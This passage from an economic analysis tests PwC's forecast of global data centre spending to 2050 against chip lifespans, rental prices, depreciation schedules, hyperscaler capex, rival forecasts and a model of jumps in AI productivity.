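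Chip life has a larger effect on spending in PwC's later years, because replacements make up more of the total. The estimates below assume that PwC's central scenario uses an average life of five years and that nine-tenths of equipment purchases in 2050 are replacements. With the same capacity and prices, spending in 2050 would be about $2.2 trillion if chips lasted four years, $1.8 trillion at five, $1.55 trillion at six and $1.2 trillion at eight (author's calculation). Spending that year would therefore be more than a quarter lower at six years than at four, the two ends of PwC's range.

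PwC's published scenarios all assume the same useful life for chips. The $22 trillion to $50 trillion range comes from different rates of AI adoption, so it understates the uncertainty if chips could last much longer or shorter than PwC expects.

### What customers pay for older chips

Rental prices are the most direct evidence of how long chips remain useful, since customers would not pay for hardware that could no longer do valuable work. In 2026, cloud companies were still charging substantial prices to rent Nvidia's A100 and H100 GPUs by the hour, though the A100 was announced in 2020 and the H100 was released in 2022.

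Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that on 1 September 2026 customers were renting 90% of the A100s listed by the providers it tracks, up from 74% six months earlier. The hourly price rose 20% over the same period, even though providers listed 13% more A100s. Ornn sells data on computing prices and has an interest in a busy rental market.

H100 rental prices also rose. 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on 7 September, up 22% in a month. The newer H200 cost $4.56 and the B200 $6.75. On the measure used in EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), the B200 had reached $9.52 by 28 November, and H100 and H200 prices had risen again that week.

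The exact rental prices are less reliable than the general picture. In mid-October, an index of completed H100 rentals was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Comparing the advertised price in one month with the completed-rental price in another can therefore mislead.

Ornn also estimates hourly prices for long contracts. The table compares them with the price of a one-month contract.

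| Chip | Price of a five-year contract | Implied price in years four and five | Age of chip design when contract ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 80% | 74% | 11.3 years |
| H100 | 60% | 47% | 9.4 years |
| H200 | 44% | 33% | 7.8 years |
| B200 | 54% | 31% | 7.5 years |
| B300 | 54% | 43% | 6.5 years |

If these estimates are right, all five chips will still earn money after the four to six years that PwC allows. But the ages are counted from each design's announcement, so a particular chip may be years younger. Ornn's analysts also produced the long-term prices themselves, and no buyer or seller is bound by them.

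The A100 is popular partly because it suits some kinds of work. Ornn calculated the cost of running gpt-oss-120b, a freely downloadable AI model that uses only a small part of its network for each word. At full use, the cost per million output tokens (the pieces of words a model produces) was $0.12 on an A100, $0.27 on an H100 and $0.15 on a B200. On an older model that uses its whole network, the B200 was cheapest at $0.16, against an estimated $0.28 for the A100. These costs depend on rental prices, so the A100 looks economical partly because it is cheap to rent, and its owner may earn much less from it than when it was new.

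A shortage could explain much of why chip rents have been strong. 정 attributes the rise in H100 prices to demand from companies that could not get enough of Nvidia's newer chips, and Lee and Greenbaum acknowledge the same possibility. They think A100 and H100 rents point to useful lives of five to six years or more, but only if the rents reflect lasting value. If chipmakers catch up with demand, customers will probably stop renting the oldest chips first.

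Resale prices would show what buyers expect a chip to earn over the rest of its life. *AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, treats rents as a substitute, because renting gives most customers the same access to older hardware as buying it second-hand. But unlike a buyer, a customer who rents for a month takes no risk on what the chip will be worth in three years. Occupancy figures can also overstate demand for old hardware, because they exclude chips that owners have already scrapped.

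High rents in 2026 therefore show that owners can rent out six-year-old chips during a shortage, but they are little guide to 2035, when owners following PwC's cycle will be replacing chips bought between 2029 and 2031. Chips due for replacement in 2050 will date from the mid-2040s, and nobody knows how quickly chip designs will be improving then.

### Why owners replace chips that still work

Some chips fail physically. Lee and Greenbaum name wear as one limit on useful life but give no failure rates. Even a fairly high rate would not force an owner to replace every chip after five years. If 5% of chips failed beyond repair each year, 77% would still work after five years and 60% after ten. At 10% a year, 59% would still work after five years and 35% after ten (author's calculation with invented rates). Failure rates from today's chips would help predict repair costs over the next few years,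 but they might not apply to later designs, which may run hotter or use different materials.

MBI Deep Dives' *The Shape of Compute Curve* quotes an executive at a GPU cloud company who says it still has usable GPUs that it has fully depreciated. This suggests that some chips outlast their accounting schedules. The executive, whose company sells computing time on these chips, does not say what share of the original chips survived.

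A chip will usually become uneconomic to run before it physically fails. CITP says an old chip becomes worthless once its electricity and cooling cost more than customers will pay for its work. The H100 was far from that point in 2026. If an H100 and its share of the server and cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, and electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power costs 14 cents an hour. The rental price in October was $2.74 an hour.

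An owner may replace a profitable chip much earlier if electricity is scarce. The old chip takes up power that a newer one could use to earn more. Ignoring interest and the time lost during installation, replacement pays when

R_new − R_old > C / L

where R_new and R_old are the yearly revenues from a megawatt of new and old chips, C is the cost of new equipment per megawatt, and L is its life in years. Take Van Nieuwerburgh's $40 million per megawatt and a life of five years, which makes the new equipment cost $8 million a year. If old chips earn $20 million a year and new ones would earn $30 million, the owner gains by replacing them, although the old chips still make money. If new chips would earn only $25 million, the owner should wait. These revenues are invented.

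An owner that can get another megawatt of power can run both generations of chips. Owners therefore tend to replace chips sooner when power is short and keep them longer when chips are short. Both shortages existed in 2026, and PwC's fixed replacement cycle of four to six years does not show which one PwC expects to last.

### Depreciation schedules and the argument over them

Depreciation is a yearly charge that spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life, which companies have to estimate. Amazon extended its estimate for servers from three years to four in January 2020, and other hyperscalers followed, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The three largest cloud companies later moved to six years.

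Companies' estimates of equipment life have since diverged. *Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) reports that Amazon cut its estimate for some equipment from six years to five in early 2025, citing faster technological change, especially in AI. Amazon also recorded about $920 million in charges for equipment it had decided to retire early. In the same reporting season, Meta extended its estimate for most of its servers and networking equipment to five and a half years. Among smaller companies that rent out GPUs, CoreWeave uses six years and Nebius four, according to Bizety's *GPU Depreciation*.

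Microsoft made a different change in July 2026, extending the assumed life of its data centres and offices from 15 years to 25. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, attributed this to "our operating history and expected use of these assets", according to CFO Dive. The change does not affect servers, but it supports PwC's assumption that buildings last much longer than their contents. It also moves many future leases out of reported capex. Microsoft's expected capex for calendar 2026 fell from about $190 billion to about $175 billion, though its plans did not change, according to *Microsoft* by techstock01.

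Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, accuses large technology companies of inflating their profits by assuming that their AI chips will last unrealistically long. He estimates that they will understate depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, according to Fortune (2025). He expects the chips to become obsolete in two or three years, according to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*.

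Burry's concern has a precedent in Bitcoin mining. DSHR's Blog (2025), whose author worked at Nvidia in its earliest days, points out that miners spread the cost of their machines over five years, even though more efficient models made them uneconomic after about 16 months. But Bitcoin miners compete for the same limited supply of new coins, so one miner's faster machine reduces everyone else's income. AI companies can find new customers and new uses as computing gets cheaper, so their old chips are more likely to stay in use.

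Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, responded to the rise in H100 rents by saying that the company's hardware is durable and productive and that rental demand is strong. Analysts at Alpine Macro told Fortune that software written for new chips can also improve the performance of older ones, including the five-year-old A100. Rents in 2026 support Huang and Alpine Macro so far. If every generation of chips lasted only two or three years, most A100s and H100s would have been obsolete by then.

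Cooper doubts that different depreciation schedules are evidence of dishonesty, because accounting rules ask how long a particular company expects to use an asset. A company that sells its chips after three years can reasonably choose a shorter life than one that moves them to less demanding work. The company that sells should also subtract the expected sale price before calculating depreciation, which narrows the difference in annual charges. A company that chooses too long a life eventually has to report higher depreciation or a loss.

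Cooper is more concerned about the accounting rules themselves. International rules require companies to depreciate significant parts of a large asset separately, but US rules do not. For example, a system might contain $60 million of chips that last four years and $40 million of other equipment that lasts nine. Depreciating it as one asset with an average life of six years gives a charge of $16.7 million a year. Depreciating the two parts separately gives $19.4 million in each of the first four years.

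Companies also apply a new estimate of a chip's life only to future years. If a company spreads the cost of a $50,000 chip evenly over six years, it records $25,000 of that cost in the first three. If it then decides the chip will last only four years, it records the remaining $25,000 in the fourth, and the profits it has already reported don't change.

If Burry is right that AI chips have short lives, and companies still want the same capacity, they will have to spend more than PwC expects. Replacing chips every three years would raise annual spending in 2050 to about $2.8 trillion, using the same assumptions as before. But short lives could also make AI too expensive to justify replacing the chips. Longer lives would help the companies' profits but reduce the spending PwC forecasts.

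Depreciation schedules show how long managers expect their current equipment to last, but they do not determine when a company will buy more, since it can keep using a chip after writing off its cost or scrap it before then. The estimates have also changed too often to support a forecast for 2050. Within about five years, Amazon changed its estimate from three years to four, then to six, and then back to five for some equipment. That range is wider than the one PwC assumes for the next quarter-century.

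### What falling AI prices do to old chips

AI is getting cheaper much faster than the chips that run it are. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises Epoch AI's measurements of the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

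Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites research that found prices fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.23-fold on another. Roodman and Bye acknowledge that test scores are an imperfect guide to what customers pay for useful work. But they find that AI prices have fallen about six times as fast as the price of computing, so better hardware can explain only part of the decline. More efficient models and software explain much of the rest, and companies may also have cut their profit margins.

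These improvements can keep an old chip useful for longer. If new software lets it complete 13 times as many tasks while the price per task falls 13-fold, its revenue stays the same, provided customers buy the extra tasks. A company can also use an old chip for work that once needed the newest hardware.

The same fall in price can shorten the chip's life if the improvements work better on newer hardware. An old chip that completes only six times as many tasks would lose more than half its revenue. Some new models may need more memory than the old chip has, or a number format it does not support. If demand grows more slowly than efficiency, companies will need fewer chips and can switch off the oldest ones first.

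Epoch's measurements cannot show which effect will be stronger, because they track the price of a result, not the income from a particular chip. They are also a poor basis for long-range forecasts. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls by 66% a quarter at first but by only 32% a quarter two years later. If prices instead kept falling 13-fold every year from 2026, a task would cost about one ten-billionth as much by 2035. PwC's estimate would then require demand for AI to grow almost as fast to keep the same number of megawatts in use.

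## Spending to 2030 in company accounts and other forecasts

PwC compares its forecast to a cone that widens over time, because companies' plans make near-term demand easier to predict. It forecasts that annual spending will rise from roughly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.1 trillion in 2030, or about 8% a year. These early figures can be compared with the quarterly accounts of the companies that spend most of the money, and with several other forecasters' totals for the same years.

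### Spending in 2026

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capex from July to September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Four quarters at that rate would total $840 billion, more than PwC expects the world to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026.

The table shows the third quarter and how full-year forecasts have changed, in billions of dollars. Microsoft's January figure is Fitzgerald's estimate.

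| Company | Third quarter | 2026 forecast in January | 2026 forecast in July | 2026 forecast in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 140+ | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Total | 210 | 640+ | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The companies raised their spending plans by at least $80 billion in six months. Alphabet's July forecast was well above the $187.8 billion that analysts had predicted on average, according to S&P Global (2026). The combined July total would have been about $15 billion higher if Microsoft had not changed how it accounts for leases.

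Spending for the year could exceed the October total. Amazon's $220 billion covers only cash purchases, while Fitzgerald's quarterly figure also includes finance leases, long leases that accounting rules treat much like purchases. If Amazon repeats its third quarter and the other three meet their forecasts, the four companies will have spent about $755 billion to $775 billion by Fitzgerald's measure (author's calculation).

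Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October because other companies were late delivering data centre capacity that it had arranged to lease. Customers still wanted more than Azure, its cloud computing business, could supply, and Azure's revenue grew 48% in the quarter, according to Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, attributed part of the growth to engineers getting more work out of existing equipment. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said the company had raised the throughput of its Copilot AI assistant by more than 50% in three months.

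PwC assumes that customers will use up any capacity that better technology frees. Microsoft's engineers freed capacity during the quarter, and its customers bought it. But those customers were already waiting for more, so this is only limited evidence of what would happen once supply caught up.

The accounts also support PwC's split between equipment and buildings, which puts equipment at 70% of spending worldwide. Roughly three-quarters of Microsoft's capex in the quarter went on short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs. At Alphabet, servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of spending on technical infrastructure. However, some of the recent growth in Microsoft's equipment spending came from higher memory and storage prices and bought no additional computing.

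### Is $800 billion enough for the whole world?

PwC's $800 billion covers everyone's spending, yet it is only about $70 billion above the four companies' forecasts. The figures need several adjustments before they can be compared.

Amazon's capex also includes warehouses. Its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion of capex in the third quarter. Removing the other 35% from Amazon's annual forecast lowers the four companies' total from $730 billion to about $650 billion. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), a working paper that collects capex figures from five firms' filings, lists $65 billion for Oracle, another large cloud company. Adding Oracle and adjusting for 2% inflation gives a total of about $700 billion in PwC's 2025 dollars (author's calculation).

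That leaves $100 billion for everyone else, including Chinese technology companies, data centre landlords, governments and businesses with their own server rooms. Wachter and Wachter found that xAI and four smaller companies that rent out GPUs spent $38 billion in 2025. PwC's figure for 2026 therefore looks low, but it is hard to know by how much because the five companies' capex includes offices and land, which PwC may not count, and because PwC rounds its figure.

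Hyperscalers' accounts can also leave out data centres that they use. Meta owns 20% of two projects that are expected to cost $41 billion in total, and will start paying rent on the one in Texas in 2028 and the one in Louisiana in 2029. Its share of the construction cost is $8.2 billion, and Fitzgerald was unsure whether even that would appear in its reported capex. A forecast of physical investment like PwC's should include the whole $41 billion. When a hyperscaler buys computing time from a smaller cloud company, accounting rules treat the payment as a running cost, so the smaller company records the capex and the hyperscaler doesn't.

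### Plans for 2027

None of the companies had given a formal capex figure for 2027 by the end of October 2026, but Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expected its capex to "increase significantly". Microsoft expected its spending to accelerate in the first half of 2027. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion, unless the AI industry deliberately slows down.

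Wachter and Wachter reached nearly the same figure in June using a more detailed method. They estimated each company's 2027 capex from its contracts, leases and revenue forecasts.

| Company | Capex in 2025 | Forecast for 2026 | Estimate for 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $132 billion | $200 billion | $285 billion |
| Alphabet | $91 billion | $180 billion | $255 billion |
| Microsoft | $65 billion | $175 billion | $250 billion |
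| Meta | $72 billion | $135 billion | $195 billion |
| Oracle | $21 billion | $65 billion | $105 billion |
| Total | $381 billion | $755 billion | $1,090 billion |

The 2025 figures for Microsoft and Oracle cover financial years that ended in June and May respectively, so growth between 2025 and 2026 is somewhat exaggerated. Amazon and Alphabet have each raised their forecasts by about $20 billion since Wachter and Wachter compiled the 2026 column, so its figures for those two companies are now too low.

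If spending rises in a straight line between PwC's published years, the world will spend about $875 billion in 2027. The estimated total for the five companies alone is about $950 billion, even after removing 35% of Amazon's capex and two years of inflation at 2%. Adding $100 billion for everyone else would bring the world total to $1.05 trillion, close to PwC's forecast for 2030 (author's calculations).

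PwC's figure for 2030 could still be right. The same straight line gives a five-year total of roughly $4.75 trillion, which would leave an average of just under $1 trillion a year for 2028 to 2030. Spending would have to peak in 2027 or soon afterwards and then level off or fall slightly. In PwC's April outlook, construction slows after 2027, which would fit such a path, but PwC has not described its September forecast this way.

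Companies can change their plans for 2027, and Amazon, Alphabet and Meta have a reason to, since all three spent more in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Suppliers may also deliver late, as they did to Microsoft, and that would move spending into 2028.

### Money spent and money promised

Companies have promised far more than they have spent. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not yet started. These total $1.08 trillion and extend past 2031, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. The total is more than five times what Alphabet expects to spend on capex in 2026.

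Not all of this money will become capex. Alphabet's agreements cover energy and inventory as well as equipment for its own data centres, and it sells some of its AI chips to other companies. Rent on an ordinary lease is a running cost. The commitments show that Alphabet expects to need a great deal of computing into the early 2030s, but adding them to a capex forecast would mix capex with other kinds of spending.

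Microsoft's leases that had not yet started grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter. They have start dates up to Microsoft's 2031 financial year. Such leases give some support to the forecast for the next few years, because a tenant usually cannot leave one without paying. Some contracts, such as Meta's four-year leases at Hyperion, are more flexible.

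Customers have also committed to buying from the cloud companies. Microsoft had $677 billion of signed business that it had not yet delivered, 73% more than a year earlier. It expects to record about 30% of that as revenue within twelve months, and the contracts last 2.3 years on average.

Adding up announcements from different companies can count the same spending several times. Suppose an AI developer agrees to pay a cloud company $100 billion over five years. The cloud company then orders $60 billion of chips and signs a $20 billion lease with a developer, which borrows to put up the building. The announcements total $180 billion before anyone mentions the loan, but the only physical investment is the chips and the building. (These figures are invented.)

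Contracts with AI developers are nevertheless an important reason to expect more capex. Wachter and Wachter based their 2027 estimate for Amazon partly on commitments by OpenAI to use 2 gigawatts (GW) of Amazon's Trainium chips and by Anthropic to use 5 GW. They cite costs of about $10 billion to $40 billion per gigawatt of AI capacity. At those costs, the combined 7 GW would require $70 billion to $280 billion over several years (author's calculation).

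However, a few customers account for much of the promised money. An analyst on Microsoft's October call put OpenAI at 11% of the company's revenue for the quarter. Nadella said he wanted a broad base of customers, and that selling large amounts of capacity to four of them was "not a business as far as I'm concerned". If one of the large AI developers could not pay, several cloud companies would have to revise their plans at once.

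Even firm commitments cover only a small part of PwC's forecast. About $26.9 trillion of the $31.6 trillion, or 85%, falls after 2030 (author's calculation), when most of the contracts companies have disclosed will have ended or be close to ending.

### The deals in the news story

Semafor reported PwC's forecast alongside four developments. The American chip company Qualcomm had announced a large AI chip deal with Amazon. TikTok was expanding its data centres in Finland as part of a $14 billion programme across the European Union. Japan was committing another $60 billion to quadruple its data centre capacity by 2033, and the Philippines was introducing an AI "master plan".

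Any chips Amazon buys from Qualcomm will be part of the capital spending it has already forecast, so the deal may change which supplier gets the money without changing the total. TikTok is expanding for its own use, and video apps needed data centres long before the AI boom. A national plan is further from actual spending than a chip order, since a government still has to find the money or persuade companies to invest.

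The two sums in the story total $74 billion over several years, less than Amazon alone spent in the third quarter of 2026.

Announced sums are also hard to convert into capacity. Japan's $60 billion would pay for about 5.5 GW of buildings at $11 million per megawatt, but about 1.5 GW of complete AI training campuses, with chips and power connections, at Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of $41 million per megawatt (author's calculations).

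Announcements like these are weak evidence for PwC's forecast. Oxford Economics used lists of planned projects for the years to 2030, so a project on such a list can't also confirm the forecast. Completed data centres would be a better test.

### Rival totals for the next few years

Other forecasts for the same period vary widely. The table compares each with PwC's forecast for the same years, using straight lines between PwC's published figures to estimate the years in between (author's calculations). Van Nieuwerburgh covers only the United States, so the comparison uses 48% of PwC's world total, the US share over the full twenty-five years. The Morgan Stanley figure is from the bank's 2025 research, as cited by Van Nieuwerburgh, and the comparison leaves out 2025 because PwC's forecast starts in 2026.

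| Forecaster | Years | Total | What it covers | Starting point | PwC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JLL | 2026–2030 | $3 trillion | All data centres, worldwide | New capacity, in gigawatts | $4.75 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley | 2025–2028 | $2.9 trillion | Hyperscalers' additional computing needs | Demand for computing | $2.6 trillion, without 2025 |
| McKinsey | to 2030 | $6.7 trillion | All data centres, with some power supply | Demand for capacity | $4.75 trillion |
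| Goldman Sachs | 2026–2031 | $7.6 trillion | AI only, with new power supply | Expected sales of Nvidia chips | $5.9 trillion |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | 2026–2032 | $8.2 trillion | United States, with power connections | Announced and planned projects | $3.4 trillion |

PwC's forecast is near the low end of those that cover every kind of data centre. Forecasters disagree too much about the next five years for near-term uncertainty to be as small as PwC's cone of uncertainty suggests.

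JLL's total is lower mainly because it expects less spending on equipment. *Data centre outlook 2026* (Milburn, 2026) reports that JLL expects the world's data centre capacity to rise from 103 GW to 200 GW by 2030 and values the new buildings at $1.2 trillion. PwC's figures suggest about $1 trillion for buildings over the same five years, so the two largely agree on construction. But that leaves about $3.7 trillion for equipment in PwC's estimate, far more than the $1 trillion to $2 trillion that JLL expects tenants to spend. Filling the additional 97 GW with AI equipment at Goldman Sachs's prices would cost $2.6 trillion (author's calculation). Companies must also spend money replacing equipment in the existing 103 GW.

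McKinsey's forecast is higher than PwC's even after subtracting spending on power. About $1.3 trillion of McKinsey's total goes to suppliers that build power plants and transmission lines and provide cooling and electrical equipment. Subtracting all of it would leave $5.4 trillion.

Morgan Stanley's forecast of $2.9 trillion has dated quickly. Wachter and Wachter's figures put five companies' capex at $2.2 trillion for 2025 to 2027. If those companies kept spending at the 2027 rate, their total would pass $2.9 trillion in the summer of 2028, even without the other investors that Morgan Stanley included (author's calculation).

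Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $8.2 trillion is the furthest from PwC's. He starts with potential growth of up to 200 GW in American data centre capacity between 2026 and 2032, compared with about 50 GW already operating and 36 GW under construction, and prices all of it at the cost of an AI training campus. Growth of 200 GW would require building nearly 29 GW a year in the United States, while JLL expects about 20 GW a year worldwide. Developers often announce more projects than they finish, and ordinary cloud data centres cost less to equip, so the figure is better read as the cost of building every announced project.

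### Why Goldman Sachs expects faster growth

Lee and Greenbaum, who produced Goldman Sachs's estimate, published enough of their method for readers to roughly reconstruct the estimate. They started with Wall Street's forecasts, as of 3 March 2026, of Nvidia's data centre revenue. They assumed Nvidia would receive 75% of all spending on AI computing, then worked out the buildings and power that the chips would need.

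They add new power supply, at $2,500 per kilowatt, to their prices for GPUs ($26.8 million per megawatt) and buildings ($15 million per megawatt). A data centre needs 1.2 kilowatts of supply for each kilowatt its computers use. They assume existing sites will provide 15% of the space in 2026. The total is about $42.6 million per megawatt, of which 63% is for equipment, 30% for buildings and 7% for power (author's calculation).

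This method gives $765 billion for 2026. Excluding power, the total is about $710 billion, of which equipment makes up 68%. PwC's $800 billion also includes traditional data centres, and its equipment share is 70%. The two forecasts therefore start with similar totals, although one is based on chip sales and the other on economic growth.

The forecasts then diverge quickly. Lee and Greenbaum forecast that annual spending will reach $1.6 trillion in 2031. Their total implies an average of $1.31 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030, compared with $0.99 trillion in PwC's forecast (author's calculation).

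Differences in scope hide part of the gap. Without power, Goldman's $7.6 trillion would be about $7.1 trillion. If that is in nominal dollars, as analysts' revenue forecasts normally are, 2% inflation would reduce it to about $6.6 trillion in PwC's 2025 dollars. PwC's $5.9 trillion includes traditional computing. If traditional computing has the same share as in McKinsey's total, a little over a fifth, about $4.6 trillion is left for AI. On this rough basis, Goldman expects about $2 trillion more AI spending than PwC over six years (author's calculation).

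The companies' plans for 2027 are closer to Goldman's path, but that does not make Goldman's figures for later years reliable. Stock analysts tend to base their forecasts on recent orders, and Nvidia's orders have been growing very fast. Lee and Greenbaum call their work a framework for testing assumptions, not a forecast of future spending.

The 75% share is another weak point, because the rest of the calculation depends on it. For a given forecast of Nvidia's sales, a lower share means higher sales for other chipmakers. The total would be $8.8 trillion if Nvidia's share were 65%, and $6.7 trillion if it were 85% (author's calculations). Alphabet and Amazon design their own AI chips, so the share could fall considerably. But they might then buy fewer chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia's sales would also be lower than analysts expected.

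Lee and Greenbaum think a move to cheaper chips would mostly change who earns the profit. Nvidia keeps about 75% of its data centre chip revenue after direct costs, so its customers have a strong reason to look for alternatives. Like PwC's forecast, the Goldman baseline assumes that customers would buy more computing if it became cheaper, which would leave total investment about the same.

### A model in which AI advances in jumps

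PwC's central scenario has no sudden changes in what AI can do. Wachter and Wachter instead use a model in which AI becomes much more productive in rare jumps, and companies rush to invest after each one. They use the companies' investment to infer how large a jump the companies must believe has already happened. Economists call this revealed preference because it relies on how people spend their money rather than what they say.

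In the model, the most profitable amount of AI capital rises in proportion to productivity. If productivity increases by a factor of g, companies will want g times as much capital. Their investment over the following four years is

I = K × (d + (g − 1) + 3dg)

where K is the value of AI capital before the jump and d is the share that has to be replaced each year. The first term replaces worn-out or obsolete capital in the first year. The second pays for the expansion. The third replaces capital at its new, larger size for three more years.

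Wachter and Wachter set annual depreciation, d, at 25%, which corresponds to a four-year life for servers and GPUs. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022. If that was just enough to replace a quarter of their capital, K was $620 billion. Their investment from 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion, including forecasts for 2026 and 2027. Assuming that the last dollar they invest just breaks even, g is about 2.7, which means the companies are investing as if AI had made their capital and workers in this sector 2.7 times as productive.

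The result does not depend much on the estimate for 2027. If capex that year matched 2026, g would be 2.4. A chip life of six years would reduce it to 2.3 (author's calculations). g varies more between companies, from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, which started with very little AI capital and has expanded fastest.

The second half of the exercise is more speculative. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. They chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about whether a jump will happen, and did not estimate it from data. These assumptions produce the three outcomes below. The fourth column is the annual investment needed to replace equipment once companies have adjusted to the new conditions.

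| Scenario | Further jumps by 2030 | Probability | Annual replacement | AI capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | $441 billion | $1.8 trillion |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | $1.2 trillion | $4.7 trillion |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | $3.2 trillion | $12.8 trillion |

PwC's path reaches about $1.1 trillion in 2031, very close to the middle scenario in Wachter and Wachter's model. The match is partly luck, since PwC covers all data centres and the model started with five American companies. But it suggests what PwC's path would require, because spending in the model stays at that level only if AI makes one more leap as large as the one that set off the current boom.

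With no further jump, companies have built more than they need, and annual spending falls to well under half of the estimate for 2027. With two further jumps, annual spending rises to nearly three times that estimate. Replacement at these rates from 2031 to 2050 would cost $8.8 trillion with no further jump, $23.7 trillion with one and $63.8 trillion with two (author's calculation). PwC expects $26.9 trillion over those years. Its published range for the entire forecast is $22 trillion to $50 trillion. The lowest outcome is probably below that range, and the highest is far above it.

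These long-run sums are only illustrations because they leave out ordinary economic growth and any jumps after 2030. Wachter and Wachter infer from share prices that the chance of a later jump is about 4% a year.

Investment could be very uneven between now and 2031. If companies could adjust instantly, they would invest $1.7 trillion in 2028 to prepare for a possible jump. In 2029 they would invest $5.8 trillion if the jump came and $741 billion if it did not. In practice factories and power supplies cannot adjust that fast, so Wachter and Wachter assume that companies close only a third of the gap each year. This assumption makes the swings smaller but does not eliminate them.

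The model has trouble explaining the boom so far. In a standard model of investment, spending surges after a single jump and then slows down, but actual spending has accelerated since 2024. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge this and suggest that manufacturing delays and power shortages may explain it. Companies might also have discovered the size of the opportunity gradually, or might already be investing in anticipation of the next jump. If they are anticipating another jump, the one they believe has already happened would be smaller than 2.7.

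### How soon the next jump could come

Wachter and Wachter support their choice of 2028 to 2030 with forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people. In March 2026, the median forecast on the forecasting website Metaculus for the arrival of artificial general intelligence was about 2028, and the middle half of predictions ran from late 2026 to 2031. Four years earlier, the median had been around 2060. An older survey of 2,778 AI researchers estimated a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

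Some heads of AI companies expect much more spending than PwC does. In a February 2026 interview, Dario Amodei of Anthropic spoke of the industry spending "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029" on infrastructure. Elon Musk has predicted that the economy will double within five or six years. Wachter and Wachter calculate that AI with the abilities Amodei describes would take about one jump more than their singularity scenario. Amodei and Musk run companies that need investors to pay for data centres, so they have a financial interest in their predictions. They also make many of the decisions that will determine how much the industry spends.

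PwC's faster-adoption scenario changes only how quickly people take up AI, so it does not test these possibilities. An AI system that could do the work of a skilled employee would increase demand for computing even if the number of users stayed the same.

Very rapid AI progress in the next few years would be more likely to make PwC's forecast too low than too high. More capable AI could reduce the cost of a given result and delay the need for new capacity, but companies already have more demand than they can meet, and most would probably use cheaper AI for more work, at least at first.

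### The case for a slowdown

Sceptics doubt that AI will raise productivity enough to justify the investment. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise the productivity of the American economy by only about 0.7 percentage points over ten years. He based this on estimates of which tasks AI could do and how much money it would save. In Wachter and Wachter's model, even the moderate scenario adds about 5 percentage points to economic growth by 2030. They report that newer studies using Acemoglu's approach also find much smaller effects than the investment figures imply.

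One side must be badly wrong, and the investment figures alone cannot show which, because they reflect what managers believe and managers can all be too optimistic at once. Competition may make this worse. If five companies each build enough data centres to win the same customers, each plan can look sensible on its own while the total is too large. Wachter and Wachter tested an extreme case in which each company expects to be the only survivor. The implied jump was still at least a doubling for every company, so this kind of race would not explain all of the spending.

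Acemoglu's approach also has a weakness, because it depends on a list of tasks that AI could do when the researcher compiled it, and AI systems have improved greatly since 2024. Such an estimate can be accurate for the tools it covers and still be of little use for forecasting 2030.

A different objection is that a shortage of physical work, such as building, transport and laboratory experiments, may limit the benefits of AI. If better software is useful only alongside that work, growth will slow when the work cannot keep up, and companies could have excellent AI systems but no reason to keep expanding their data centres as fast. Lee and Greenbaum describe a related risk in which construction delays make investors doubt that revenue will arrive in time, and companies postpone or shrink their plans as a result.

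The size of the economy also limits how long capex can keep growing at its present pace. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the five companies' worldwide capex equals about 2.4% of US GDP in 2026 and would reach 3.4% in 2027. If it kept growing at 44% a year, the rate they expect in 2027, it would reach $3.3 trillion by 2030, or about 9% of US GDP (author's calculation). That is conceivable only if AI is already making the economy grow much faster by then.

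Growth in spending will therefore almost certainly slow before 2030 unless AI has begun to transform the economy by then. PwC's forecast requires growth to slow from near-doubling in 2026 to an average of about 8% a year through 2030, with no lasting collapse in spending afterwards. Steady growth in cloud computing and regular equipment replacement could produce this pattern. But the companies' plans for 2027 already point to a higher peak than PwC's published figures show, which would leave spending with further to fall if customers need less than expected.

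## Limits from electricity, local opposition, chip trade and data rules

PwC expects investors to provide enough capital for its $31.6 trillion forecast. But it calls electricity "the binding constraint" in every region, meaning the limit that projects hit first. Local opposition, trade restrictions on chips and rules that keep data inside a country could also reduce the spending or move it elsewhere.

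### Electricity demand to 2030

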